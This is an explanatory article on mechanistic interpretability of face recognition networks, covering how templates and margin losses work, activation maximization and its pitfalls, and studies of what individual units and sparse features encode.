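# Mechanistic interpretability of face recognition networks: activation maximization, sparse autoencoders and what they reveal

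## How face recognition networks work and why their templates are hard to read

A face recognition network is a neural network that turns a photograph of a face into a list of numbers, usually 512. This list is called a template, or face embedding. Two templates should be similar when the photographs show the same person and not otherwise. Phones, border gates and surveillance systems recognize people by comparing templates. The method is very accurate, but nobody chose what the numbers should mean, and a person reading a template cannot tell whether the face is old or has a beard.

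Mechanistic interpretability researchers try to understand a neural network by working out what its internal parts represent. Most of this research concerns language models, but since 2024 a few researchers, most of them at the University of Ljubljana, have applied it to face recognition with two main tools. Activation maximization synthesizes an image that strongly activates a chosen part of the network. A sparse autoencoder rewrites a template as a combination of a few entries from a large learned dictionary.

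### From photograph to decision

*Bias Mitigation in Face Recognition via Demographic-based Supervised Contrastive Learning* (Linghu, Mohammad and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a traveller at an automated border gate. The passport chip holds one photograph, and a camera at the gate takes another. Software finds the face in each picture and locates five landmarks: the centres of the eyes, the tip of the nose and the corners of the mouth. It then rotates, scales and shifts the picture until the landmarks fall on standard positions. This alignment puts the left eye, for example, in roughly the same place in every image. The resulting crop is usually 112 by 112 pixels (Hurtik and Sochor, 2026, *Toward Sub-1 kB Identity-Preserving Face Compression*).

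The encoder, which is the network itself, reduces the crop from 37,632 numbers (112 × 112 pixels in three colours) to 512. Many encoders are convolutional networks, which have dozens of layers. Each layer slides small filters across its input, and each filter produces a feature map, or channel, that records how strongly its pattern appears at each position. In a residual network (ResNet), the most common design, the layers are grouped into blocks, and shortcut connections add each block's input to its output. By the last convolutional layer, the face has typically shrunk to a 7 by 7 grid with many channels. A face encoder keeps the grid positions separate and passes all the values to a final layer that outputs the template, whereas an image classifier often averages over the grid first.

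Other encoders are transformers. A vision transformer (ViT) cuts the image into patches and uses a mechanism called attention to mix information among all of them. A Swin transformer confines the mixing to small windows, which shift from layer to layer.

To compare two templates $x$ and $y$, the software computes their cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between them:

$$s(x,y)=\frac{x\cdot y}{\|x\|\,\|y\|}$$

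The value is 1 when the templates point in the same direction and 0 when they are perpendicular. The gate opens if the value reaches a fixed threshold.

Raising the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases another. *Contamination at the Operating Point* (Dai, Taha and colleagues, 2026) defines the false match rate (FMR) as the share of different-person pairs that score at or above the threshold, and the false non-match rate (FNMR) as the share of same-person pairs that score below it. In practice, an operator picks a tolerable FMR, scores many different-person pairs, and sets the threshold so that only that share scores at or above it. That threshold also determines the FNMR. The paper lists published results for one ResNet-50 on IJB-C, a standard benchmark. The network wrongly rejects 2.5% of same-person pairs when the FMR is one in a thousand, and 9.6% when it is one in a million,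 the level at which the US standards institute NIST reports its visa and border tests.

At such low rates, a few of the most easily confused pairs determine the threshold, so error figures are sensitive to who is in the test set. When Dai and colleagues removed from a vision transformer's test set the people who also appeared in its training data, the FNMR rose 3.6-fold at an FMR of one in ten thousand and 13.9-fold at one in a million. Removing the same number of people at random had no such effect. An encoder separates people from its training set better than it separates other people. This also matters for interpretability, because researchers often study templates of people who were in the encoder's training set.

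### How the margin shapes the template

The template gets its geometry from the loss, the quantity that training tries to make small. Deng, Guo and colleagues (2018), in *ArcFace*, introduced a loss that is still the common reference point. During training the network is a classifier. A temporary last layer stores one vector for each person in the training set, which serves as the centre for that person's photographs. For a photograph of person $y$, the procedure scales the template and all the centres to length one and measures the angle $\theta_j$ between the template and each centre $j$. It then adds a fixed margin $m$ to the angle with the correct centre, and to that angle only. The loss for the photograph is

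$$L=-\log\frac{e^{s\cos(\theta_y+m)}}{e^{s\cos(\theta_y+m)}+\sum_{j\neq y}e^{s\cos\theta_j}}$$

where $s$ is a scaling constant. Deng and colleagues set $s$ to 64 and $m$ to 0.5 radians, about 29 degrees.

Suppose a photograph's template lies 40 degrees from its own person's centre and 60 degrees from the centre of the only rival. Without a margin, the two scores are 64 cos 40° ≈ 49 and 64 cos 60° = 32, so the loss is practically zero and training has almost nothing to correct. With the margin, the first score falls to 64 cos 69° ≈ 23, below the rival's, and the loss rises to almost 9. Training can reduce the loss by moving the template towards its own centre, but the scores become equal only when the angle has shrunk from 40 degrees to about 31. Over millions of photographs, this pulls each person's templates close together.

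Deng and colleagues measured the margin's effect by training the same network with and without it. On Labeled Faces in the Wild (LFW), a test set of people absent from their training data, the average angle between a template and the mean of its person's templates fell from 34.0 to 28.1 degrees. The average angle between a person and the nearest other person rose only from 65.6 to 66.6 degrees. For people the network wasn't trained on, then, the margin mainly tightens each person's bundle of templates rather than pushing the bundles apart. This raised accuracy on a harder test, which pairs frontal with profile views, from 89.8% to 95.6%.

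Two variants of this loss recur in the interpretability studies. CosFace subtracts the margin from the cosine instead of adding it to the angle, so the score for the correct identity becomes $s(\cos\theta_y-m)$. *AdaFace* (Kim, Jain and Liu, 2022) varies the margin with image quality, which it estimates from the length of the template before scaling. Training therefore emphasizes hard examples when the photographs are good and easy examples when they are poor.

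### Outputs without names

Once training ends, Deng and colleagues discard the layer of person centres and keep only the encoder. This lets a deployed system handle strangers, since enrolling someone adds a stored template without changing the network. It also removes the labelled outputs that researchers use to study classifiers. A classifier of everyday objects has an output for "bear", so researchers can synthesize an image that raises this output, or trace which pixels of a photograph raised it, and they know in advance what the result should look like. A face encoder has no output for a particular person, for beards or for age. Researchers can still maximize coordinate 217 of the template, but they have no label against which to check the resulting image.

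Training does not require individual coordinates to mean anything. The loss depends only on angles, and rotation preserves angles. Rotating all templates and centres together in their 512-dimensional space would therefore change every coordinate without changing the loss or any match decision. Details of the network's layers may still favour some axes over others, so a coordinate could turn out to be readable as a by-product of those details.

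Templates nevertheless hold more than identity. Linghu and colleagues note that training methods that remove demographic information from templates often make recognition worse, because that information helps tell people apart. Templates can also contain unwanted information. Kim and colleagues warn that when a training photograph is too degraded to identify anyone, a network can lower its loss by using clothing colour or image resolution.

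One hypothesis for how all this fits into 512 numbers is superposition, an idea from research on other neural networks in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions by giving them overlapping directions. For example, a template of only two numbers, which is a point in a plane, might have to record three features. Each feature gets an arrow of length one, with 120 degrees between neighbours: glasses at (1, 0), a beard at (−0.5, 0.87) and a hat at (−0.5, −0.87). A face with only glasses lies at the tip of the first arrow. Projecting that point onto the three arrows gives 1 for glasses and −0.5 for each of the others, so the rule "positive means present" reads it correctly. A face with glasses and a beard lies at the sum of their arrows, (0.5, 0.87), and the rule also reads its projections of 0.5, 0.5 and −1 correctly. But when all three features are present, the arrows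 cancel and the point falls on the origin, where a face with none of them also lies.

The scheme therefore works as long as the features rarely all occur together, but it makes single coordinates misleading. The first number in the example moves one way for glasses and the other way for beards and hats, so it doesn't represent any one of them. A 512-dimensional space has far more room. The cosine between two random directions is typically about 0.04 in size, compared with 0.5 in the plane, so thousands of features could coexist with little interference.

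Whether face templates are built this way is an empirical question. Unreadable coordinates do not prove it, since a template with only a few features along rotated axes would be just as hard to read. In either case, it makes sense to look for directions rather than read coordinates one at a time, as sparse autoencoders do.

### Where the evidence lies and what the parts represent

Most work on explainable face recognition (XFR) produces heat maps, which colour the regions of a photograph that mattered for a decision. Grad-CAM, a standard method for classifiers, works backwards from a class score to the last feature map and enlarges the result to the size of the photograph. A face encoder has no class score, so LEAM, the method introduced in *Explainable AI for Analyzing Person-Specific Patterns in Facial Recognition Tasks* (Borsukiewicz, Klein and Samhi, 2025), starts from the cosine similarity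 between two photographs of one person. Across nine encoders and 1,000 people, the nose accounted for 19% to 30% of the most relevant area. Covering the most relevant 1% of pixels lowered the similarity by 0.115, while covering random places lowered it by 0.029. Another method, CorrRISE, hides random patches of the photographs and records how the score changes. *FAME* (Zhang and Günther, 2026) changes a photograph in many small steps to lower its similarity to another, and uses the size of the change at each pixel as the map. Its experiments also cast doubt on the enlarging step in Grad-CAM, because in deeper face encoders, cells in the top row of the last feature map drew on pixels from the middle of the face.

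A heat map shows which regions of a face the encoder relied on, but not which features within them. If it highlights the nose, the encoder may be responding to the width of the nose, a shadow beside it or the bridge of a pair of glasses. In mechanistic interpretability, researchers start from a component, such as a channel or a direction in template space, and try to establish what it responds to across all faces. They might conclude that a direction stands for thick glasses, then test this by editing the glasses out of a photograph and checking that the response disappears. Such a finding describes the encoder in general and does not by itself explain why two particular photographs matched.

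### The studies and their encoders

Research on this subject is recent. In *Investigating the Interpretability of Biometric Face Templates Using Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, a machine learning workshop paper, Rot and Grm (2024) converted templates into sparse codes and looked for the photographs that activated each component most strongly. They used synthesized images as a second check on each interpretation.

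A larger team, Rot, Jutreša and colleagues, then built a public software library around the same idea. *FaceMINT*, published online in 2025, combines activation maximization, several kinds of sparse autoencoder and a search for the photographs in a dataset that produce the strongest activations. The team argues that popular explanation methods such as LIME and SHAP, which score segments of the input image, reveal nothing about the network's intermediate layers. They inspected features manually and found some for infants and thick glasses, among others. In *SCOUT* (August 2026), Todorov, Rot and colleagues replaced much of the manual inspection with searches by written description, and used the features they found to edit templates directly.

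FaceMINT covers two encoders, the convolutional AdaFace and the transformer SwinFace. Todorov and colleagues list these two as ADA-iR50 and SWIN-T and use four encoders in all:

| Encoder | Loss | Architecture | Training set |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADA-iR50 | AdaFace | ResNet, 50 layers | MS1MV2 (5.8 million images) |
| ARC-iR100 | ArcFace | ResNet, 100 layers | WebFace42M (42 million) |
| ADA-ViT | AdaFace | Vision transformer | WebFace4M (4 million) |
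| SWIN-T | CosFace | Swin transformer | MS1MV2 (5.8 million) |

All four networks take 112 by 112 crops and output 512 numbers. They are a fair sample of the established designs, but not of the newest. For a benchmark in August 2026, Hurtik and Sochor chose four encoders as their main reference models. One was a 100-layer ResNet trained with the ArcFace loss, which they say is still the de facto open baseline. The others were LVFace, a vision transformer that won the academic track of an ongoing face recognition competition; TopoFR, a ResNet whose training is designed to preserve the topological structure of the input images; and EdgeFace, a network of under two million parameters for small devices. Neither FaceMINT nor SCOUT examines LVFace, TopoFR or EdgeFace.

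Both studies train their sparse autoencoders on templates from Glint360K, which holds about 17 million images of 360,000 people. WebFace42M, with some two million people, is larger, although Rot and colleagues call Glint360K the largest public face dataset. According to *Partial FC* (2020), Glint360K combines a cleaned version of an earlier collection, Celeb-500K, with MS1MV2, the dataset used to train ADA-iR50 and SWIN-T. Perhaps a third of the templates from these two encoders therefore come from photographs used to train them. MS1MV2 also includes 47% of the people in LFW, the dataset on which Todorov and colleagues test their edits, according to an earlier audit that Dai and colleagues cite. Margin losses arrange the templates of people in the training set differently from those of other people, so some of the structure that a sparse autoencoder finds may exist only for people in the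 training set. Rot and colleagues discarded features that responded to a single person, which removes the most obvious cases of memorization but not this broader difference.

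## Activation maximization: synthesizing the image that excites a unit, channel or layer

In activation maximization, a researcher picks a part of a network and searches for the image that makes it respond as strongly as possible. This reverses the usual procedure of supplying a photograph and measuring how strongly each part responds. According to the survey *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization* (2019), Erhan, Bengio and others introduced the method in 2009. Researchers often call the resulting images feature visualizations.

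Rot and colleagues write the goal as

$$I^*=\arg\max_I\,\bigl(a(I)-R(I)\bigr)$$

where $a(I)$ is the activation of the chosen part for the image $I$. The regularization term $R(I)$ is a penalty that grows as the image becomes noisier or otherwise less plausible.

### One run, from noise to picture

*Feature Visualization* (Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert, 2017) gives the settings used on GoogLeNet, a convolutional classifier of everyday photographs. A run starts from random noise. At each step, the program shifts the image by up to 16 pixels, rescales it by up to 5%, rotates it by up to 5 degrees and shifts it again by up to 8 pixels. It then passes the image through the network and reads the activation. Backpropagation, which normally computes how to adjust a network's weights, here computes how the activation would change if each variable of the image changed slightly. The program moves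 these variables a little in the direction that raises the activation and leaves the weights alone. Olah and colleagues took 2,560 steps per image, but a run can instead stop once the activation reaches a chosen level.

The random shifts and rotations are there because a plain run produces no readable picture. Olah and colleagues found that it fills the image with fine, meaningless patterns that excite the network strongly, for reasons they do not fully understand. One likely cause is that layers which shrink the grid introduce checkerboard patterns into the gradient. The large number of inputs must also contribute. Suppose a unit adds up all 37,632 numbers of a face crop, each multiplied by a weight of 0.1 or −0.1. Changing every number by 0.01, up or down to match the sign of its weight, raises the activation by about 38, although a person would hardly see the difference. The random shifts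 suppress patterns that depend on exact pixel positions, because these no longer excite the unit when the picture moves.

This remedy is more limited for face encoders because they train on aligned crops. A 16-pixel shift is a seventh of the width of a 112-pixel crop, and shifts that large would put faces in positions absent from the training data.

### A unit worked by hand

A unit with four inputs is enough to show what the penalty does. Let the image be a square of two by two grey pixels, where 0 is mid-grey, positive values are brighter and negative values are darker. The top row is $p_1, p_2$ and the bottom row is $p_3, p_4$. The unit computes

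$$a=3p_1-3p_2+p_3-p_4$$

so it responds to images that are bright on the left and dark on the right, especially in the top row. Without a penalty there is no best image, because doubling every pixel of a good one doubles the activation. An L2 penalty, here half the sum of the squared pixel values, changes the objective to

$$3p_1-3p_2+p_3-p_4-\tfrac12\left(p_1^2+p_2^2+p_3^2+p_4^2\right)$$

The gradient for each pixel is now its weight minus its current value. Suppose the starting noise is (0, 1, 1, 0), which gives an activation of −2. Moving each pixel by half its gradient produces (1.5, −1, 1, −0.5) and an activation of 9. The next step produces (2.25, −2, 1, −0.75) and an activation of 14.5. The run converges on (3, −3, 1, −1), where the activation is 20.

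For a linear unit, activation maximization produces a copy of the unit's weights as an image. Units deep inside an encoder are nonlinear, so their gradient changes as the image changes. The objective can also have many local maxima, so runs that start from different noise may end in different images.

### Unit, channel or layer

The activations of a convolutional layer form a block of numbers $a[c,u,v]$, with $C$ channels on a grid of $H$ rows and $W$ columns. Rot and colleagues define three targets on it:

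$$a_{\text{unit}}=a[c,u,v]$$

$$a_{\text{channel}}=\frac{1}{HW}\sum_{u,v}a[c,u,v]$$

$$a_{\text{layer}}=\frac{1}{HWC}\sum_{c,u,v}a[c,u,v]$$

A single unit in an early or middle layer depends on one region of the image. The image synthesized for that unit shows a pattern in that region and stays close to the starting noise elsewhere. This can be informative for aligned faces, where the region may always contain the same feature, such as the left eyebrow. The synthesized image does not show whether the same filter responds to the pattern in other regions. A template coordinate is also a single unit, but it has no grid position and depends on the whole face.

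The channel target averages one filter's response over all positions, so optimization tends to fill the image with copies of the pattern that excites the filter. The repetition makes the pattern easy to recognize, but the image no longer shows where on a face it occurs. Olah and colleagues used this target for most of their pictures.

The layer target is the hardest to interpret because it mixes every channel. Olah and colleagues squared the activations before summing them, which gives the most weight to channels that are already strongly active and enhances whatever the layer responds to in the current image. FaceMINT uses a plain mean. For a template of 512 numbers, this measures how far the template extends along the direction in which all coordinates are equal. Training gives that direction no more meaning than it gives a single coordinate, so an image synthesized for "the last layer"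 may show a face without summarizing what the layer encodes.

When the target is a template coordinate, activation maximization can also raise it by lengthening the whole template instead of changing its direction, even though matching depends only on the angle between templates. Rot and colleagues note that template length is related to image quality in both AdaFace and SwinFace, so part of what the synthesized image shows may be features linked to high image quality. Maximizing the cosine between the template and the chosen axis would avoid this.

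### What the program adjusts: pixels, frequencies or a small network

The program can adjust pixels directly, or it can adjust any other variables from which it can compute an image, as long as it can calculate gradients through that computation. The choice of variables, called the image parametrization, strongly affects the picture even when the target and the penalty stay the same. FaceMINT offers four parametrizations.

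**RGB pixels.** The optimization adjusts the red, green and blue values directly, starting from random draws from a normal distribution. Nothing connects neighbouring pixels, so this option is the most prone to noise.

**Decorrelated frequencies.** Here the variables are the strengths of wave patterns, from broad gradients to fine checkerboards, which an inverse Fourier transform adds up into an image. Neighbouring pixels in photographs are usually similar, so broad patterns carry most of the energy. The program therefore scales the variables so that a unit change in a broad pattern alters the image more than a unit change in a fine one. Red, green and blue also tend to rise and fall together in photographs. The program measures their covariance in training images and factors the covariance matrix by Cholesky decomposition to obtain colour variables that vary independently.

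The four-pixel unit shows the effect. Its weights are twice a left-right edge, (1, −1, 1, −1), plus a checkerboard, (1, −1, −1, 1). Starting from a grey image, the first gradient step on the pixels therefore adds edge and checkerboard in a ratio of 2 to 1. If the optimizer instead adjusts the amounts of the two patterns, with the checkerboard scaled down by half, the checkerboard's gradient is half as large and each unit of change adds half as much checkerboard. The first step then adds edge and checkerboard in a ratio of 8 to 1. The best image is still (3, −3, 1, −1), and a long enough run will reach it. But in a deep network with many local maxima, a different route can lead to a different image. Olah and colleagues could not tell how much of the improvement they saw came from the faster route and how much from reaching different maxima.

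A **compositional pattern-producing network (CPPN)** is a small network that takes a pixel's coordinates and outputs its colour. The program adjusts this network's weights. Nearby coordinates produce similar colours, so the image consists of smooth shapes, and fine texture is hard to produce.

**Deep Image Prior (DIP)** generates the image with a U-Net, a convolutional network that combines information at several scales. The method starts with random weights and adjusts them to raise the activation, without first training the U-Net on photographs. The "prior" is the tendency of such an architecture to produce coherent shapes more easily than noise. *Explaining Deep Face Algorithms through Visualization* (John, Balasubramanian and Jawahar, 2023) tested DIP on a related task, reconstructing a photograph from the internal activations of VGG-Face, an older face recognition network. DIP gave high-quality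 reconstructions without using any other face images, whereas a method that only penalized high frequencies could not restore the colours.

Olah and colleagues released their techniques in Lucid, a library for Google's TensorFlow software. Lucent reimplements part of it for PyTorch, the framework that FaceMINT uses. Rot and colleagues adapted both libraries to face encoders.

### Penalties and transparency

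The L1 penalty subtracts the absolute pixel values instead of their squares. In the four-pixel example, suppose the pixels must stay between −1 and 1 and the L1 penalty has a weight of 2. Brightening the top-left pixel by one unit raises the activation by 3 and the penalty by 2, so the pixel goes to 1. The top-right pixel goes to −1 for the same reason. In the bottom row, the activation would rise by only 1 per unit, less than the penalty, so both pixels stay at 0. An L1 penalty blanks out the parts of an image that contribute little, whereas an L2 penalty keeps them at low contrast. The L2 formula printed in the FaceMINT paper is a sum of terms $\sqrt{(I-\varepsilon)^2}$, with $\varepsilon$ a small constant. Each term equals $|I-\varepsilon|$, so the penalty as printed acts almost exactly like L1.

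Total variation penalizes differences between neighbouring pixels. Adding a quarter of the sum of squared neighbour differences to the L2 penalty in the example moves the best image from (3, −3, 1, −1) to about (1.33, −1.33, 0.67, −0.67). The image is more even, because the top row now has twice the contrast of the bottom row instead of three times. But the left-right edge, the real signal, has also lost more than half its strength in the top row. Olah and colleagues warn that penalties on fine detail suppress genuine edges along with noise.

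The transparency channel, or alpha channel, addresses a different problem. In a finished picture, a viewer cannot tell the parts that raised the activation from those that are just there. The program therefore adds a fourth value to each pixel, its opacity $\alpha$, and before every pass through the network it blends the image with a random background $B$:

$$I'=\alpha I+(1-\alpha)B$$

It also multiplies the activation by one minus the average opacity. An image that is 80% opaque and reaches an activation of 10 scores 2, while one that is 30% opaque and reaches 7 scores 4.9. Optimization therefore favors keeping only the regions that matter to the activation and making the rest transparent.

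A diversity penalty applies when the program synthesizes several images for one target together. For each image it computes a Gram matrix, which records how strongly each pair of channels is active at the same positions:

$$G_{kl}=\sum_{u,v}a[k,u,v]\;a[l,u,v]$$

The penalty is the sum of the cosine similarities between the Gram matrices of different images, so it pushes the images apart in texture and style. In one GoogLeNet example, a single image suggested that a unit responded to the tops of dogs' heads. When Olah and colleagues added the penalty, some images had no eyes and one had edges curving the other way, so they concluded that the unit mostly responded to fur texture. The penalty can also force in unrelated details, such as eyes, only because they make the images differ.

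### Pictures from face networks

Researchers synthesized images for face-selective units long before the recent work on templates. *Building high-level features using large scale unsupervised learning* (2011) searched for the image that most excited a face-selective unit, keeping the image's total strength fixed instead of subtracting a penalty. The optimized image looked like a face, and so did the 48 test images that excited the unit most. The paper recommends using both, since the top test images may reflect noise and the optimization may stop at a local maximum.

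The starting image can determine the result. *Learning to see people like people* (2017) maximized the output of a network that predicts how attractive people find a face. Starting from random values produced a picture that was hard to interpret, although it seemed to emphasize the eyes. Starting from a photograph of a face produced a picture that highlighted the eyes, nose, cheeks and outline. The second picture is easier to interpret, but much of its layout comes from the photograph.

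John and colleagues applied the method to a face recognition network, VGG-Face, using an L2 penalty. The first six convolutional layers produced simple patterns, the next three produced more complex ones, and layers 10 to 13 produced facial features and parts of faces. The outputs for individual people produced whole faces. The researchers also compared the last convolutional layer with that of a network trained to estimate head pose. The recognition network's pictures contained eyes and noses of many shapes, while the features in the pose network's pictures varied little in shape but were turned in different directions. This comparison is more informative than any single picture because it links a difference between the pictures to a difference in training.

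Rot and colleagues applied the method to two newer encoders, AdaFace and SwinFace. In each, they visualized an arbitrary template unit, the last layer and a channel in an early layer, using all four parametrizations for each target. RGB pixels and frequencies worked well for the early channels, which respond to edges and repeating patterns. For the template unit and the last layer, DIP gave the clearest facial structure, and CPPN gave similar but more smeared images. The RGB and frequency images matched in shape but not in colour. For each target, the content was "somewhat consistent" across parametrizations.

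The team judged the pictures by eye, checking whether each resembled a face and had eyes, a nose and a mouth in the right arrangement. They attribute the success of DIP and CPPN to priors that favour face-like images. Yet neither prior contains any information about faces, since CPPN favours smooth shapes and DIP favours coherent ones. The facial layout must come from the encoder, which counts in the pictures' favour, but not necessarily from the chosen unit. Any late unit of a face encoder may produce a face, so a viewer can learn about one unit only from how its picture differs from those of other units. Judging face-likeness does not measure those differences, and a comparison with randomly chosen directions in template space would have helped.

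### What maximization can miss

In *Face Attributes as Cues for Deep Face Recognition Understanding*, Diniz and Schwartz (2021) started with 40 attributes labelled in the CelebA dataset and searched a recognition network for the units that encode them, rather than synthesizing an image for each unit and guessing the unit's meaning from it. They considered synthesized images too subjective, and too numerous to inspect for every unit of a deep network.

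Their network was a ResNet-50 trained to identify people, with no attribute labels. For each attribute and each layer, they took 2,048 faces, half with the attribute and half without, and compressed the layer's outputs to eight numbers with partial least squares, a method that keeps the combinations most useful for predicting the attribute. They then trained a simple classifier on those numbers. They also scored each unit's contribution, using a measure called variable importance in projection, and repeated the prediction from the best single unit. The table gives the accuracy (%) of these predictions on CelebA's test set, next to that of the same network retrained on the attributes.

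| Attribute | Best single unit | Best whole layer | Network retrained on attributes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Male | 96.2 | 97.7 | 98.2 |
| Eyeglasses | 96.1 | 98.3 | 99.5 |
| Wearing a hat | 96.3 | 97.5 | 98.9 |
| Brown hair | 64.2 | 74.0 | 86.2 |
| Average of all 40 | 77.4 | 83.1 | 90.2 |

For a few attributes, one unit predicts almost as well as a whole layer. Most of these units are in the middle of the network. In the last layers, the best eight units predicted most attributes much less accurately than the full layer did, which suggests that the information is spread over many units by the time it reaches the template. For attributes that vary between photographs of one person, such as blur, accuracy declined with depth, as expected from training that discards such variation.

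Diniz and Schwartz conclude that maximizing the activation of hidden units does not necessarily show correctly what they encode. They took the eight units most useful for detecting glasses in one layer and, for each unit, separately averaged the 100 faces that excited it most and the 100 that excited it least. Glasses did not always appear in the high-activation average. A unit can signal glasses through low activation, and an image that maximizes its activation would then show a face without them. Synthesizing a second image that minimizes the activation would catch such cases for units that can take both high and low values.

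### Do the pictures help people predict a unit?

Olah and colleagues argue for synthesizing images, even when datasets contain millions of real ones, because optimization can in principle separate what causes a unit to respond from what merely correlates with the response. Photographs that excite a unit share the pattern that causes the response, but also whatever tends to occur with that pattern. Optimization adds only what raises the activation. If the photographs for some unit all showed bearded men in dark suits, a synthetic image might show that only the beard mattered.

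Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, tested how useful such pictures are to people. They used Inception V1 (GoogLeNet) and the method of Olah and colleagues. Ten participants saw reference images that strongly excited a channel and others that barely excited it, then chose which of two new photographs would excite the channel more. With synthetic references they chose correctly in 82% of trials (chance was 50%). With natural references they reached 92%, answered about 3.7 seconds faster and were more confident. In a second experiment with 23 participants, the gap under the same conditions was larger, at 72% against 91%. Experts did no better than lay people, and picking channels known for clear pictures made little difference.

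The synthetic images were informative, but photographs found by search were more so. The test favoured both, because the two photographs in each trial came from opposite extremes of the channel's range. One could object that natural references have an unfair advantage when the test images are also natural. Borowski and colleagues reply that explanations are meant to predict how a network behaves on natural images, which is a fair answer for a system that will only ever receive photographs. But the experiment doesn't settle the argument about causes, because a participant who thinks a channel responds to dark suits when it actually responds to beards will still usually pick the right photograph, as long as the two occur together. That mistake would matter to someone who wanted to edit the feature.

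### Can the pictures be trusted?

Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, showed that a network's owner can make these pictures show almost anything. Synthetic images look very different from photographs, especially early in the optimization, so the researchers added to Inception V1 a small classifier that tells the two apart with 99.5% accuracy. Its output controls a pair of gates that pass on a unit's normal activation for photographs and a decoy's activation for synthetic images. Activation maximization then produces a picture of whatever the decoy responds to, in one case the Mona Lisa, while the network's accuracy on photographs falls only from 69.1% to 68.7%.

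A second way to manipulate these visualizations needs no classifier. Synthetic images usually excite units far more than any photograph does, so Geirhos and colleagues added filters that become active only above the range photographs produce. Activation maximization then gave nearly the same image for all 512 units in one layer of a ResNet-50, and the network's accuracy did not change. An auditor using activation maximization on a supplier's face encoder would therefore have to trust that the supplier had not manipulated it.

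The same paper also examined unmanipulated networks. For each class of Inception V1, the team compared how units in earlier layers responded to photographs of the class and to the synthetic image for it. In the first two thirds of the network, the synthetic image of a crocodile and a photograph of a crocodile produced responses no more alike than photographs from two different classes did. The responses became more similar only in the last third. A synthetic image can therefore produce the same output through largely different intermediate responses, so it may reveal little about how the network processes photographs.

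In three ResNets, between 2.3% and 4.4% of units never became active on any training image. Inception V1 had only 11 such units. Synthetic pictures of entire silent channels looked just as meaningful as those of working ones, so a convincing picture is no evidence that the network uses the pattern.

Geirhos and colleagues also proved that activation maximization cannot, in general, predict how an unknown function behaves on other inputs. A function's maximum limits its other values but does not determine them. Prediction is possible only under strong assumptions about the function. The researchers suggest training networks whose internal structure makes the synthesized images more reliable, and report preliminary evidence that more linear processing paths help.

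### Staying closer to real images

Another response is to change the objective. In *VITAL*, Görgün, Schiele and Fischer (2025) argue that older methods produce repetitive and irrelevant patterns on modern networks, including vision transformers, because they maximize activations without limit. This applies even to MACO, which refines the frequency approach by fixing the strength of each frequency at its typical level in photographs and optimizing only the phases, which determine where the patterns fall.

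VITAL matches the activation distributions of real images instead of maximizing the target. It starts with real images or image patches that strongly excite the chosen unit and records the distribution of activations in each channel of several layers. It then adjusts a synthetic image until its activations have similar distributions, by sorting both sets of values and reducing the differences between the sorted lists. This corrects pictures covered with copies of one pattern, because they have too many high values in some channel. For units inside the network, VITAL also multiplies each activation by an estimate of its relevance to the target, which keeps out background that merely occurs alongside the pattern.

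Görgün and colleagues tested VITAL on five architectures trained on ImageNet, a collection of everyday photographs. They found its pictures easier to understand than those of earlier methods, including in a study with human participants. But VITAL has a drawback that Olah and colleagues had already described for strong priors. The more a method draws on real images, the harder it is to tell what comes from the network and what from the images. Face encoders would add another difficulty, because sorting the values discards their positions and nothing in the matching itself puts the eyes above the nose. Görgün and colleagues acknowledge that VITAL, like its rivals, struggles with complex spatial arrangements.

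Rot and Grm check their reading of the photographs against a synthesized image. Agreement between the two is stronger evidence than either alone, particularly if the person judging the synthetic image has not seen the photographs first. Disagreement is harder to interpret, because the reading of the photographs may be wrong or the optimization may have failed. Optimization failed more often with SwinFace than with AdaFace.

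## What single units respond to

The simplest way to find out what a unit responds to is to run many photographs through the network and look at those that activate the unit most. FaceMINT offers this as dataset image search. The program sorts the photographs by the unit's activation and displays the top ones, and a researcher looks for what the faces have in common. This method requires no optimization, and every picture is a real face. One pass through the dataset is enough for all 512 template coordinates and for any other direction in template space, because the program can project the stored templates onto a new direction and sort again.

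The 100 photographs that activate a unit most strongly are only 0.0006% of the 17 million in Glint360K, and a pattern among them may not hold for the other photographs that activate the unit. One person can also account for many of those 100, since the dataset holds about 47 photographs per person. Some researchers have therefore measured how units respond across a whole dataset.

### Units selective for people and attributes

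Sun, Wang and Tang (2014), in *Deeply learned face representations are sparse, selective, and robust*, measured unit activations in DeepID2+, a network with four convolutional layers and a top hidden layer of 512 units. They trained it on about 290,000 photographs of 12,000 people. On 46,594 validation photographs, a photograph activated 292 of the 512 units on average, and the average unit was active for 57% of the photographs. They call this moderate sparsity. Which units are active matters more than how strongly they are active, since reducing every activation to on or off lowered accuracy on LFW only from 98.7% to 97.7%.

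Sun and colleagues then looked for single units that could recognize a particular person or attribute, again on LFW, whose people were absent from the training data. They chose the best unit for each person or attribute and gave the faces with and without the property equal weight. The best units reached about 97% accuracy for some people and attributes. Some units were almost always active for a given person and others almost always inactive, and both kinds were informative. Selectivity was clear for attributes such as male, Asian, child and bald, but weak for middle age and brown hair. They note that the same person may appear in photographs at different ages and with different hair colours, so these attributes help less with recognition.

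A unit can be 97% accurate at telling one person from everyone else without being a detector for that person. If 100 photographs in a collection of 10,000 show the person, and the unit is wrong on 3% of those and 3% of the rest, it picks out 97 photographs of the person and 297 of other people.

Wang, Cao and colleagues (2022), in *Face identity coding in the deep neural network and primate brain*, found similar selectivity in a face-trained VGG-16, an older convolutional design. They showed it 500 photographs of 50 celebrities. Some units responded selectively to one celebrity and others to several, and the share that responded to several grew in later layers. Units chosen for their selectivity also distinguished 50 new people. A unit that responds selectively to one celebrity among 50 would therefore probably respond to many other people in a larger collection.

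### A template in which every unit mixes everything

Parde, Colón and colleagues (2021), in *Closing the gap between single-unit and neural population codes*, studied a 101-layer ResNet whose template has 512 numbers. They calculated how much of each unit's variance across 22,248 photographs of 3,531 people came from differences between people. The average was 69%, and the lowest was 66%. Because there were only about six photographs per person, chance alone would produce 16%. Correcting for this leaves about 63%.

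Most units were only weakly correlated with one another, with 95% of pairwise correlations below 0.17 in absolute value. A few units were enough for rough recognition. With 16 randomly chosen units, two images of the same person scored as more similar than two images of different people 95% of the time. With two units, this fell to 72%.

The template contains information about gender and viewpoint (the angle of the head), but this information is spread thinly across its 512 units. Gender explained only 0.45% of the variance of an average unit, and viewpoint only 0.2%. However, a linear classifier using all the units predicted gender correctly for 91% of the photographs, and a linear regression predicted the head angle to within about 7 degrees.

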